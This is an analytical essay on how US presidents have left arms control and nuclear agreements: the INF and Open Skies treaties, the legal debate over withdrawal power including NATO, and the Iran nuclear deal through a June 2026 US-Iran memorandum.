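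Explaining the withdrawal, Trump told reporters that the United States had honored the agreement and Russia had not, "so we're going to pull out," as Good Morning America reported, but he also complained about China. It is unknown whether he would have stayed in the treaty if Russia had destroyed its 9M729 missiles in January 2019, because Russia never accepted the offer.

If Russia had never built the missile, the United States would probably have stayed in the treaty at least through Trump's first term. Trump would have had to justify leaving by pointing to China alone, and he would have lost NATO's support. Even Harris, who complained about the treaty more than most, told the Senate that the United States adhered to it "religiously, as we should." Congress had also stated in a 2014 defense law that the treaty served American security. Still, this outcome is not certain, because Bush had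 left the ABM Treaty even though Russia was complying with it and wanted to keep it. Pressure to leave the INF Treaty would also have grown as China's arsenal grew.

A breach can also justify a response short of withdrawal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Trashes Another Treaty* argues that any president would have felt obliged to respond, but that there were milder options than Bolton's, such as suspending the treaty in some form. Stephen Rademaker, a former American arms control official, told Congress in 2014 that Russia would welcome an American withdrawal as a reward. He thought the United States should make Russia alone bear the political consequences of ending the treaty. He had a good case, because the American withdrawal freed Russia to openly deploy a missile that it already had and the United States did not.

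Supporters of patience could also cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent. In 1983 the United States detected a Soviet radar whose location and direction violated that treaty. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it admitted a violation in 1989 and began to dismantle the radar in 1990. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. However, satellites could photograph the radar, while the legality of the 9M729 missile depended on its range, which a photograph does not show, so Russia could keep up its denials much more easily.

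### What followed

Neither side quickly deployed large numbers of missiles in Europe. In 2019 Putin announced a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that Russia had four battalions of them. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that in October 2020 Putin proposed inspections to verify that no 9M729s were in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the American launchers in Romania and Poland. The United States had turned down a similar exchange in Geneva.

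President Biden did not restore the treaty, which would have required Russia's agreement. In January 2022 his administration said it was willing to discuss new limits on these missiles, but it broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. In July 2024 it announced that American forces would station long-range missiles in Germany from 2026. These were to include Tomahawks and, once developed, hypersonic weapons, according to Reuters' *Echoes of Cold War* (2024). The treaty would have banned these deployments. That a Democratic president planned them makes it harder to treat the treaty's end as one administration's whim, although the invasion had changed the security situation by then.

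In October 2021 the Army tested its new Precision Strike Missile beyond 499 kilometers, the range for which it had originally designed the missile. It also developed Typhon, a mobile launcher that can fire Tomahawks from land, and sent it to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and to Australia in 2025. Liang notes that Typhon uses a variant of the Mk-41, the launcher family that Russia had complained about in Romania. This makes Russia's concern seem more plausible, though it does not show that the Romanian launchers could fire Tomahawks.

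By May 2026 the Trump administration had effectively shelved the German plan, Höller (2026) reported in *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*. Germany's defense minister, Boris Pistorius, described the plan as an agreement between Biden and then-Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Two months later Germany agreed to buy Tomahawks and station them on its own soil, according to Hallam (2026) in *Merz*. German government sources told Reuters that Washington had committed to approving the sale, including Typhon launchers, that August.

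On August 4, 2025, Russia's Foreign Ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. It said that the United States was moving toward deploying these missiles in Europe and Asia, TASS reported, citing the exercises in the Philippines and Australia as evidence. The American deployments were real, but Russia had already deployed the 9M729 when it announced the moratorium, so it had never fully observed the limit that it now blamed the United States for ending. It had also fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024. Three days before the Foreign Ministry's statement, Putin said that the Oreshnik was in serial production, and President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus expected to have it in his country in 2026.

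## Who in Washington can end a treaty: Open Skies and the president's power

Bush left the ABM Treaty and Trump left the INF Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved both. When Trump left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, he also disregarded a law Congress had passed to slow him down. A foreign government that insists on a Senate-approved treaty has little basis in American law for expecting senators to stop a president from later abandoning it, though the question is less settled than the Trump administration claimed.

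### A gap in the Constitution

The Constitution requires the Senate's approval to make a treaty but contains no rule for ending one. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, suspects that the framers simply did not think about it much. The country had only seven treaties then and no plans to leave any of them, he told the law professor Jack Goldsmith in *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?*

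Nineteenth-century presidents usually involved Congress when ending treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Congress has tried to end treaties directly only once, in 1798, when it declared by statute that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. More often it authorized or instructed the president to give notice. It did so in 1846 for an agreement with Britain on the Oregon Territory, and Secretary of State James Buchanan then wrote that Congress had "spoken their will" and that the president had a duty to conform. In 1864 Lincoln notified Britain that the United States would leave another treaty, and he got Congress's approval afterward. Presidents sometimes resisted Congress, as Rutherford Hayes did in 1879 when he vetoed a bill that ordered him to end two articles of a treaty with China.

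The first president to end treaty obligations on his own may have been William McKinley, who dropped parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899, as Bradley notes in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (2018). Ten years later, the State Department's chief lawyer still thought that acting jointly with Congress was the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Withdrawing without Congress started to become routine under Franklin Roosevelt, and presidents have since left dozens of treaties this way. Most of these exits caused no controversy, because few members of Congress cared about the treaties.

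This practice supports a president who leaves a treaty when Congress has not taken a position. Its support is much weaker when Congress has forbidden the exit, because before 2019 Congress had never passed a law to prevent or delay one. Lawyers call a power exclusive if the president can use it even when a statute forbids it. Most of the legal dispute over Open Skies and NATO is about whether the power to leave a treaty is exclusive.

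### What the courts left open

In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would recognize the government in Beijing and end the American defense treaty with Taiwan, giving the year's notice that the treaty required. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The trial judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a majority in each house. The appeals court upheld Carter's decision, but the Supreme Court, without hearing oral argument, set aside that judgment and ordered the case dismissed.

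The justices who voted to dismiss *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) disagreed on the reason. Four thought the case raised a political question, which the elected branches must settle without the courts. Lewis Powell, the fifth vote for dismissal, reasoned that there was no conflict for the Court to resolve yet because Congress as a body had not opposed President Carter. If it had, Powell thought, the Court would have had a duty to decide. Only William Brennan would have upheld Carter's withdrawal from the treaty, and only because it was part of his decision to recognize a foreign government.

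In *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), 31 members of the House sued over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. A federal judge dismissed the case, partly because it raised a political question and partly because the members lacked standing. Standing, the right to bring a case, requires a concrete, personal injury that a court can remedy. Judges have generally treated being denied a vote on withdrawal as an injury to Congress as a whole, over which individual members can rarely sue.

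Neither court therefore decided whether a president acting alone may withdraw from a treaty, and no court has ruled on a statute that forbids it. The treaty still ended in both cases, and that outcome matters most to the other country.

### The flights and the Russian restrictions

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that neither could secretly prepare a surprise attack. The Soviet Union refused. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and the United States, Russia and 22 other countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. It came into force in 2002 and had 34 parties by 2020.

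Anderson and Vaddi (2020) explain in *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?* that a country planning a flight gave three days' notice and used an unarmed aircraft with sensors of limited power. It could fly no more missions over others than it accepted over its own territory. All the parties received the photographs, which were especially useful to countries without spy satellites. The United States had good satellites of its own, and when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the treaty in 1993, it expected only "marginal direct benefit." Most of the benefit to Washington was indirect, through greater openness in Europe and cooperation with allies.

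The Trump administration accused Russia of several violations. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometers, which made it hard to see the whole territory in one mission. It barred flights within 10 kilometers of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia treats as independent states. In September 2019 it refused to let an American and Canadian flight observe a large military exercise. Washington also objected that Russia had named an airfield in occupied Crimea as a refueling stop, which implied that Crimea was Russian. Russia denied violating the treaty, called these "technical issues" and made accusations of its own.

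Other parties agreed with the United States about Kaliningrad and the Georgian border, so these complaints were not just a pretext. But it is less clear that the violations were serious enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States had already responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and two air bases. Disputes stopped all treaty flights between the two countries in 2018, but the flights resumed in 2019. According to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), an American ambassador reported in March 2020 that Russia had recently allowed a flight near Kaliningrad and had said it would be more open about exercises.

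Pompeo also complained that Russia was using its flights to map targets in the United States and Europe, which the treaty did not forbid. American generals had warned for years that Russia gained more from the flights than the United States did, which would have been a reason to leave even if Russia had complied. A country only had to give six months' notice to leave Open Skies, whereas the ABM and INF treaties also required it to cite extraordinary events.

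The allies had publicly supported the American case against Russia over the INF Treaty but did not support leaving Open Skies. Twelve European governments, including France and Germany, said they shared the concerns about Russia but still found the treaty "functioning and useful." Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said he and his French, Polish and British colleagues had repeatedly told Pompeo that Russia's violations did not justify leaving.

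### How the administration skipped the 120 days

Some members of Congress expected the withdrawal and tried to delay it. The House wanted to bar the Pentagon from spending money on an exit unless certain conditions were met, but the Senate would accept only a weaker rule. Section 1234 of the defense act that Trump signed in December 2019 required the secretaries of state and defense to notify congressional committees at least 120 days before giving notice to the other parties. They also had to certify that leaving served national security and that they had consulted those parties. When he signed the act, Trump said he would follow such rules only where feasible and consistent with his exclusive powers.

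Pompeo announced the withdrawal on May 21, 2020, and the administration told Congress and the other parties simultaneously the next day. The table compares this timeline with the one that would have resulted if the administration had sent Congress the notification on the day of the announcement and then waited.

| Step | With the 120-day wait | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Congress receives notification | May 21, 2020 | May 22, 2020 |
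| Other parties receive notice | September 18, 2020 | May 22, 2020 |
| Withdrawal takes effect | March 18, 2021 | November 22, 2020 |

If the administration had waited, the winner of the November election would have had almost two months after the new term began on January 20, 2021, to cancel the withdrawal. Instead, the withdrawal took effect 59 days before Joseph Biden became president.

Pompeo and Esper told Congress that waiting another 120 days would harm national security. This is hard to believe, because the administration had been considering withdrawal since the fall of 2019. If it had notified Congress by March 22, 2020, it could have obeyed the law and still left before the inauguration. Anderson and Vaddi cite a Guardian report that Pompeo and Esper agreed in early April to begin the withdrawal. By then it was too late to do both. The dates fit an attempt to finish before the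 election could change the outcome better than they fit a sudden emergency, though the administration did not say this was its aim.

The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and several colleagues said the early notice violated the law. The Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the withdrawal. Congress took no formal action afterward.

*U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Koplow, November 2020) discussed two ways the United States might still stay in the treaty or rejoin it. The Canadian scholar Peter Jones had suggested that the other parties could not act on the withdrawal for two months, so that Biden could rescind it as unlawful. The law professor Jean Galbraith had argued that the Senate's approval of a treaty survives a president's withdrawal, so a later president could rejoin without a new vote. If she is right, Biden would not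 have needed 67 votes in a closely divided Senate.

Biden tested neither idea. He had criticized the withdrawal as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would not seek to rejoin, because Russia had done nothing to return to compliance. Russia had announced in January that it would leave because it had failed to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass their photographs to Washington. Its parliament approved the withdrawal, which took effect on December 18, 2021. The treaty remained in force among the other parties.

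The 120 days might have kept the United States in the treaty, because cancelling a withdrawal is much easier than rejoining. Lincoln took back his 1864 notice to Britain, and in 2016 the Obama administration took back a notice it had given under a fisheries treaty. But Biden might have let the withdrawal go ahead, since his administration came to share Trump's complaint about Russian violations.

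### The Justice Department's argument

Steven Engel, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised the White House in May 2020 that Trump could ignore the 120-day notice rule. He set out his reasons that September in the office's opinion *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The office's opinions bind the executive branch but not Congress or the courts.

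Engel first had to decide whether the rule restricted the president at all. Section 1234 placed the duty to notify Congress on the two secretaries, and it did not expressly forbid an early withdrawal. Anderson and Vaddi had predicted that a court might use this loose wording to avoid the constitutional question. Engel instead reasoned that because a president must see that his subordinates obey the law, the rule in effect prohibited Trump from giving notice until the 120 days had passed. He then had to decide whether Congress could impose such a delay.

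He then argued that the president has the power to withdraw, because the president carries out treaties and using a treaty's withdrawal clause is part of carrying it out, and because only the president can speak for the country to foreign governments.

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, had already disputed this part of the argument in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018). Koh proposed a "mirror principle," under which leaving an agreement normally requires as much legislative approval as joining it did. He cited Britain, where the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's approval to begin leaving the European Union, and South Africa, where a court stopped the government from leaving the International Criminal Court without a vote in parliament. He also argued that his rule would help presidents negotiate,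 because other governments would have more reason to expect an agreement to last. The policy case for his rule is strong, but the rule is harder to defend as a description of American law, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own for about a century and most scholars accept that they may do so when Congress has not objected.

Engel's argument depended on his claim that the president's power to leave a treaty is exclusive. He relied mainly on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace on their passports. Successive presidents had refused to say which country the city belonged to. The Court held that only the president can recognize foreign governments and that Congress could not make him contradict himself. Engel argued that the country must also "speak with one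 voice" when it leaves a treaty.

Bradley thinks the comparison between recognizing governments and ending treaties fails. A president can recognize a foreign government alone but needs the Senate to make a treaty, so Congress is involved from the start. Nineteenth-century presidents claimed sole power over recognition, but they usually worked with Congress to end treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) adds that a law delaying a message to other governments is not clearly the same as a law making the president contradict himself. In the passport case, the Court also refused to accept that presidents have exclusive control of diplomatic relations in general.

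Engel next considered whether any of Congress's own powers could justify the delay. He accepted that Congress can regulate war and foreign trade, and can pass laws that override a treaty's effect inside the United States. But he thought the 120-day rule did none of this and only told the executive branch when it could talk to other governments. Goldsmith, who once ran the same office, replied in *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* that Engel had overlooked Congress's power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the powers of the whole government. Those powers include making treaties, so a rule about leaving treaties could qualify.

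Finally, Engel wrote that he had found no case in which a treaty stayed in force because Congress overruled a president who wanted to end it. In memos to other executive officials in 1979 and 1988, his office had also objected to proposals by members of Congress to put conditions on the president's power to end treaties. Neither the first proposal, which would have required Senate approval to leave an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, nor the second, which was part of a sanctions bill, passed.

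The lack of examples does not prove much, because Congress had rarely wanted to keep a treaty that a president wanted to leave. Congress has also ordered exits that a president opposed. In 1986 it overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa. The administration objected but obeyed. If Congress can order a president to leave an agreement, it is not obvious why it cannot order him to wait four months before leaving one.

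Two years earlier, in 2018, Engel's office had also taken a more modest view. It concluded that Trump could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement without further legislation, partly because Congress had "imposed no limits on his authority to withdraw," according to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*. Bradley points out that the absence of limits would not have mattered if Congress had no power to impose them.

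Engel therefore had good grounds for saying that a president can leave a treaty when Congress is silent, but much weaker grounds for saying that a president can ignore a statute. The administration sent the notice on the basis of his opinion, without needing a judge to agree, and the Justice Department had still not withdrawn the opinion by February 2026.

### Could Trump leave NATO?

In 2023 Congress passed a stronger law to protect the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO in 1949. Section 1250A of that year's defense act bars the president from suspending, ending or leaving the treaty unless two thirds of the senators present approve or Congress passes an act allowing it. It also forbids spending federal money on an unapproved withdrawal and requires the president to notify Congress at least 180 days before acting. Its sponsors were the Democrat Tim Kaine and the Republican Marco Rubio,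 who later became Trump's secretary of state.

Section 1250A avoids the main weakness of the Open Skies rule because it plainly forbids the president to leave NATO. It appears to be the first American law to forbid a president to leave a treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave one year after notifying the American government, so Trump would in effect be giving notice to his own administration.

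If Trump tried to leave without approval, anyone trying to stop him would first have to get a court to hear the case. The Congressional Research Service thinks judges would be less likely than in 1979 to call it a political question. Congress has now taken the kind of formal action that Powell found missing in *Goldwater*. The Supreme Court also held in 2012, at an earlier stage of the passport dispute, that judges can decide whether a statute interferes with the president's constitutional powers.

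Standing would be harder to establish. Few people could show that leaving NATO had injured them personally. A company might claim it had lost the easier export rules Congress grants for trade with NATO members, but it is uncertain whether that would be enough. The House or Senate would have a better chance if it authorized a suit on its own behalf. An early version of section 1250A included a procedure for authorizing such a suit, but Congress dropped that procedure from the final law. A chamber could still vote to sue after a withdrawal, though it probably would not if the president's party controlled it.

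If a court did hear the case, it would probably start from a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress had forbidden it. A president who acts against a statute can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. Trump would therefore have to show that leaving treaties is such a power, and no court has said that it is.

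The Congressional Research Service does not predict who would win. Opponents of a withdrawal could cite the Senate's role in making treaties and nineteenth-century practice. The administration could cite the passport case and *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized several presidential powers that Congress cannot restrict, including some that the Constitution does not expressly mention. Bradley thinks section 1250A should bind the president. Goldsmith agrees with much of Bradley's argument but notes that the Court did not seem to apply a very demanding standard to the president in either case.

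Bradley and Goldsmith wrote in 2019 that a president's authority to withdraw would be "much less certain" if Congress forbade it (*Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*, 2023). In late 2024, Goldsmith nevertheless predicted that Trump would probably get away with leaving NATO, because government lawyers would approve it and the courts might not intervene. This prediction is compatible with Bradley having the better legal argument.

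Even a victory in court might not keep the alliance useful. A judge could rule that the United States was still a member, but probably could not make the president send troops to defend an ally. Congress could respond by cutting budgets, refusing to confirm nominees or impeaching the president. Each of these needs a majority, and removing the president needs two thirds of the Senate. Allies would have good reason to doubt American protection long before Congress or the courts had finished.

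### What a withdrawal leaves in place

When a president withdraws the United States from a treaty, the country's obligations to the other parties end, but only Congress can repeal the laws it passed to carry out the treaty. If Trump took the country out of NATO, the statutes on visas for NATO officials and on weapons exports to member countries would remain law, although it would be unclear how some of them applied.

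Congress can also replace part of what a president has ended. After Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, under which the United States still supplies the island with defensive weapons. The act did not restore the treaty's commitment to help defend Taiwan.

Congress can pass a statute that overrides a treaty in American courts, but the United States still owes its treaty obligations to the other country and may be in breach. French negotiators argued that the 1798 act had not released the United States from its treaties with France.

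How much of an agreement survives a withdrawal therefore depends on whether it needs anything from other countries. Congress had set aside $41.5 million to repair the American aircraft used for Open Skies flights, but once Trump had left the treaty, no other member had to let them fly over its territory. By contrast, if a treaty limited American conduct and Congress had also written that limit into a statute, a president who left the treaty would still have to obey the statute until Congress repealed it.

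## Promises that were never legally binding: the Iran nuclear deal

The Iran nuclear deal was only a political commitment, so Trump could leave it by signing a memorandum. To leave the Open Skies Treaty, he had to wait six months, and he disregarded a statute to avoid waiting longer. Holding out for a treaty would probably not have helped Iran, because the Senate of 2015 would not have approved one and presidents have left treaties too.

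### What each side gave up

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas, a process called enrichment. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and nuclear weapons typically use about 90 percent. The early stages take the most work, so a country that has reached 20 percent has already done roughly nine tenths of the work of getting to 90.

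Iran concluded the deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. These were its main limits:

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 20 percent, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67 percent | 2031 |
| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 2031 |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 5,060 enriching uranium | 2026 |

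American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran also agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and to give more access to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts, and the other governments lifted sanctions on its oil, banks and shipping. Iran regained access to roughly $100 billion that foreign banks had frozen, though the US Treasury thought Iran could freely spend only about half. Washington kept most of its ban on American trade with Iran. It mainly lifted secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business there.

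The United States could take back its concessions more easily than Iran could. Before getting sanctions relief, Iran shipped about 11,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The United States left its main sanctions laws in place, and the president waived them for a few months at a time. The administration did not have to ask Congress to repeal them until 2023. Until then, a president could restore much of the pressure by letting the waivers lapse.

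### Why Obama did not seek a treaty

A treaty would have needed 67 Senate votes if every senator voted, and Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." A political commitment also allowed the United States to restore sanctions without a legal dispute if Iran cheated. Ethics & International Affairs described the choice as a gamble that later administrations would accept the deal.

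Iran's leaders knew that the next president might abandon the deal. In March 2015, during the talks, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators published an open letter to them. The senators wrote that the next president could, "with the stroke of a pen," revoke an agreement made without Congress. They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them might stay for decades. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that such a revocation would violate international law. Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate that the letter was wrong to suggest Congress could change the deal's terms, because the United States was not negotiating a legally binding plan. But the deal's nonbinding status supported the senators' main point, that the next president could drop it.

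Opposition at home can help a negotiator, who can tell the other side that Congress will reject anything weaker. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, argues that the dispute over Iran had become too partisan for this to work. With the 2016 presidential primaries approaching, Republicans in Congress had reason to contradict the White House openly and perhaps to derail the talks. Many in the White House had at first expected moderate Republicans to support a deal, but none voted for it, and Myrick considers the deal much less durable as a result.

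Congress insisted on a vote. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of May 2015, which passed the Senate 98–1 and the House 400–25, gave it 60 days to examine the deal, during which the president could not waive the sanctions laws. Congress could then pass a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber. The deal could therefore survive with the support of just over one third of one chamber. According to Ethics & International Affairs, this let members vote against the deal without having to stop it.

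The resolution never reached Obama. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on it, two fewer than needed, and 42 voted to block it. The House voted 269–162 against approving the deal. The 42 senators were enough to protect the deal that autumn, but they were 25 short of the number needed to approve a treaty.

### Trump's exit in May 2018

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran had twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, but corrected this each time. The day after Trump left the deal, the agency's director, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its commitments. Trump's administration had certified Iran's compliance to Congress in April and July 2017. That October, Mattis told senators that staying in the deal was in the national interest.

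Trump argued that the deal itself was bad because its main limits would expire, its inspections were too weak, and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. In January 2018 he said he was renewing the waivers for the last time unless European governments agreed to fix these faults. French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Angela Merkel came to Washington that spring to argue for repairing the deal. Trump withdrew from the deal on May 8. A week earlier, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had presented stolen Iranian files on past weapons work. The files were good evidence that Iran had lied about this work, but most of it dated from before 2004, so they did not show that Iran was exceeding the deal's nuclear limits.

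The deal's expiry dates were a weak reason to leave in 2018, because the limit on centrifuges had almost eight years left and the limit on the uranium stockpile almost thirteen. Trump could have stayed for the rest of his term and still left his successor time to negotiate longer limits. The complaint about expiry dates was reasonable, since a richer Iran with no limits on its centrifuges could have moved toward a bomb quickly. Trump believed renewed sanctions would force Iran to accept a better deal sooner.

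The United States restored the sanctions in August and November 2018. They were effective even though no other party had left the deal. European companies withdrew from Iran because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. Iran had been exporting about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day, but by mid-2019 it was exporting fewer than 500,000 by most estimates. Britain, France and Germany created a special payment channel to keep some trade going, but it did not complete its first transaction until March 2020.

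### How Iran behaved after being left

Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for a year after the American exit, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade. It then began to exceed them in stages:

| Date | Iranian step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and enriched uranium to about 4.5 percent |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Announced that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges |
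| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 percent |
| February 2021 | Ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent |

Iran announced the steps openly and promised to reverse them if it got its sanctions relief back. It argued that the deal let a party scale back its commitments when another party failed to meet its own. The European governments rejected that reading. At first, Iran seemed to be pressing for the deal to be restored, not just looking for an excuse to build a bomb.

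The later steps fit this explanation less well. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 and then 60 percent around the time Joseph Biden took office, although Biden had promised to rejoin the deal if Iran returned to compliance. Iran's parliament had ordered the move to 20 percent after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and the move to 60 percent followed sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. Iran probably also wanted a stronger bargaining position for the coming talks. The program could no longer be fully reversed, because Iranian engineers had learned to run more advanced centrifuges.

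By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency considers about 42 kilograms enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran's stockpile was enough for roughly ten.

### The guarantee Biden could not give

When indirect talks on restoring the deal began in Vienna in April 2021, Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again. Biden could promise only to keep the deal while he was president. In October 2021 he and his European partners declared that the United States would stay in full compliance as long as Iran did, but his successor would have been free to ignore the statement.

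Democrats and allied independents held only 50 Senate seats, too few to approve a treaty. Republicans could have blocked a bill to repeal the sanctions laws, and even if it had passed, a later president could have used general emergency powers to impose new sanctions. In February 2022, Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested that Congress could at least make a political statement of support. A month later, 49 of the 50 Republican senators said they would do everything in their power to reverse a deal that failed to meet their demands.

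Iran also looked for practical protection against a second American exit. One idea was to store its advanced centrifuges under seal inside the country instead of destroying them, so that it could restart them quickly if Washington left. Another was to give foreign companies time to finish their business in Iran after an American exit. Either arrangement would have given Washington more to lose by leaving or reduced the harm to Iran, without relying on an American legal promise.

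The talks stalled in September 2022, and the guarantee was only one of the obstacles. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and for months it had demanded that Washington remove the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, from a list of terrorist organizations. Still, Trump's exit had made any new deal worth less to Iran, because foreign companies would hesitate to invest under a deal that might last only until Biden's term ended in January 2025.

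### The return of UN sanctions and two wars

The deal itself was not legally binding, but it was tied to a UN Security Council resolution that was. Under Resolution 2231, if a participant complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions. The Trump administration tried to use the procedure in August 2020, but 13 of the other 14 Council members objected, mostly because the United States had left the deal. By leaving, it had given up its say over the only part of the arrangement that other countries accepted as law.

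On August 28, 2025, Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants in the deal, started the procedure to restore sanctions. They cited Iran's uranium stockpile and its restrictions on inspectors. The sanctions returned a month later, though Iran, Russia and China rejected them as invalid. From Tehran's point of view, Iran was being punished for exceeding the limits of a deal that the United States had abandoned first. The Europeans could answer that they had not left, and that nothing the United States did required Iran to enrich uranium to 60 percent.

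By then Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Trump had opened new talks in April 2025. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next scheduled round, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites nine days later. Talks resumed on February 6, 2026. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and American bases and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most of the Gulf's oil exports.

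The wars gave Iran a different reason for distrust. In 2018 it had learned that a later president might drop an agreement, but in 2025 and 2026 it was attacked during negotiations. No one can know whether the original deal would have prevented the wars. Myrick declines to draw a direct connection, but asks whether an agreement that both parties supported might have lasted longer and averted the conflict. Even under the deal, the number of centrifuges Iran was permitted would have begun to rise in January 2026, so a government worried about Iran would still have had cause for fear that winter.

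### The June 2026 memorandum

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April 2026. On June 17, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum that was meant to end the war and begin 60 days of talks on a final deal. The White House sent Congress the text the next day, according to Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026). Analysts quoted in Hussain's *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (2026) saw the memorandum as the familiar exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief, the same kind of bargain Trump had earlier left.

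Under the preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement, the United States would once again waive sanctions at first rather than end them, as American officials told reporters before the signing (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). It would end all its sanctions only on a schedule set by the final deal (full text in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026)). The same schedule would govern the handling of Iran's enriched uranium, which Iran would at a minimum dilute on its own soil under IAEA supervision. Until then, Iran would keep its nuclear program as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions.

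Iran got several American steps placed before talks on the final deal, which could start only after both sides had begun to carry out five paragraphs of the memorandum. Three of them required Washington to start lifting its naval blockade, let Iran export oil and release frozen Iranian funds. The other two covered the end of the fighting and Iran's promise to use its "best efforts" to give merchant ships safe passage through the strait. On June 30 Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, said that talks would not begin until the five paragraphs had been fulfilled, as Yang (2026) reported in *Iran not to enter talks with US unless MoU's certain provisions fulfilled*. The text required only that both sides begin carrying them out and continue doing so.

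Iran's caution came partly from experience. Mojtaba Khamenei, the new supreme leader, allowed the signing but made it known that he had held "a different view" of what the text should contain, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Press TV's *Leader’s advisor warns against optimism about talks with 'commitment-violating enemy'* (2026) reports that one of his advisers warned against optimism because the United States had broken promises before. Iranian state media called the approach "commitment for commitment."

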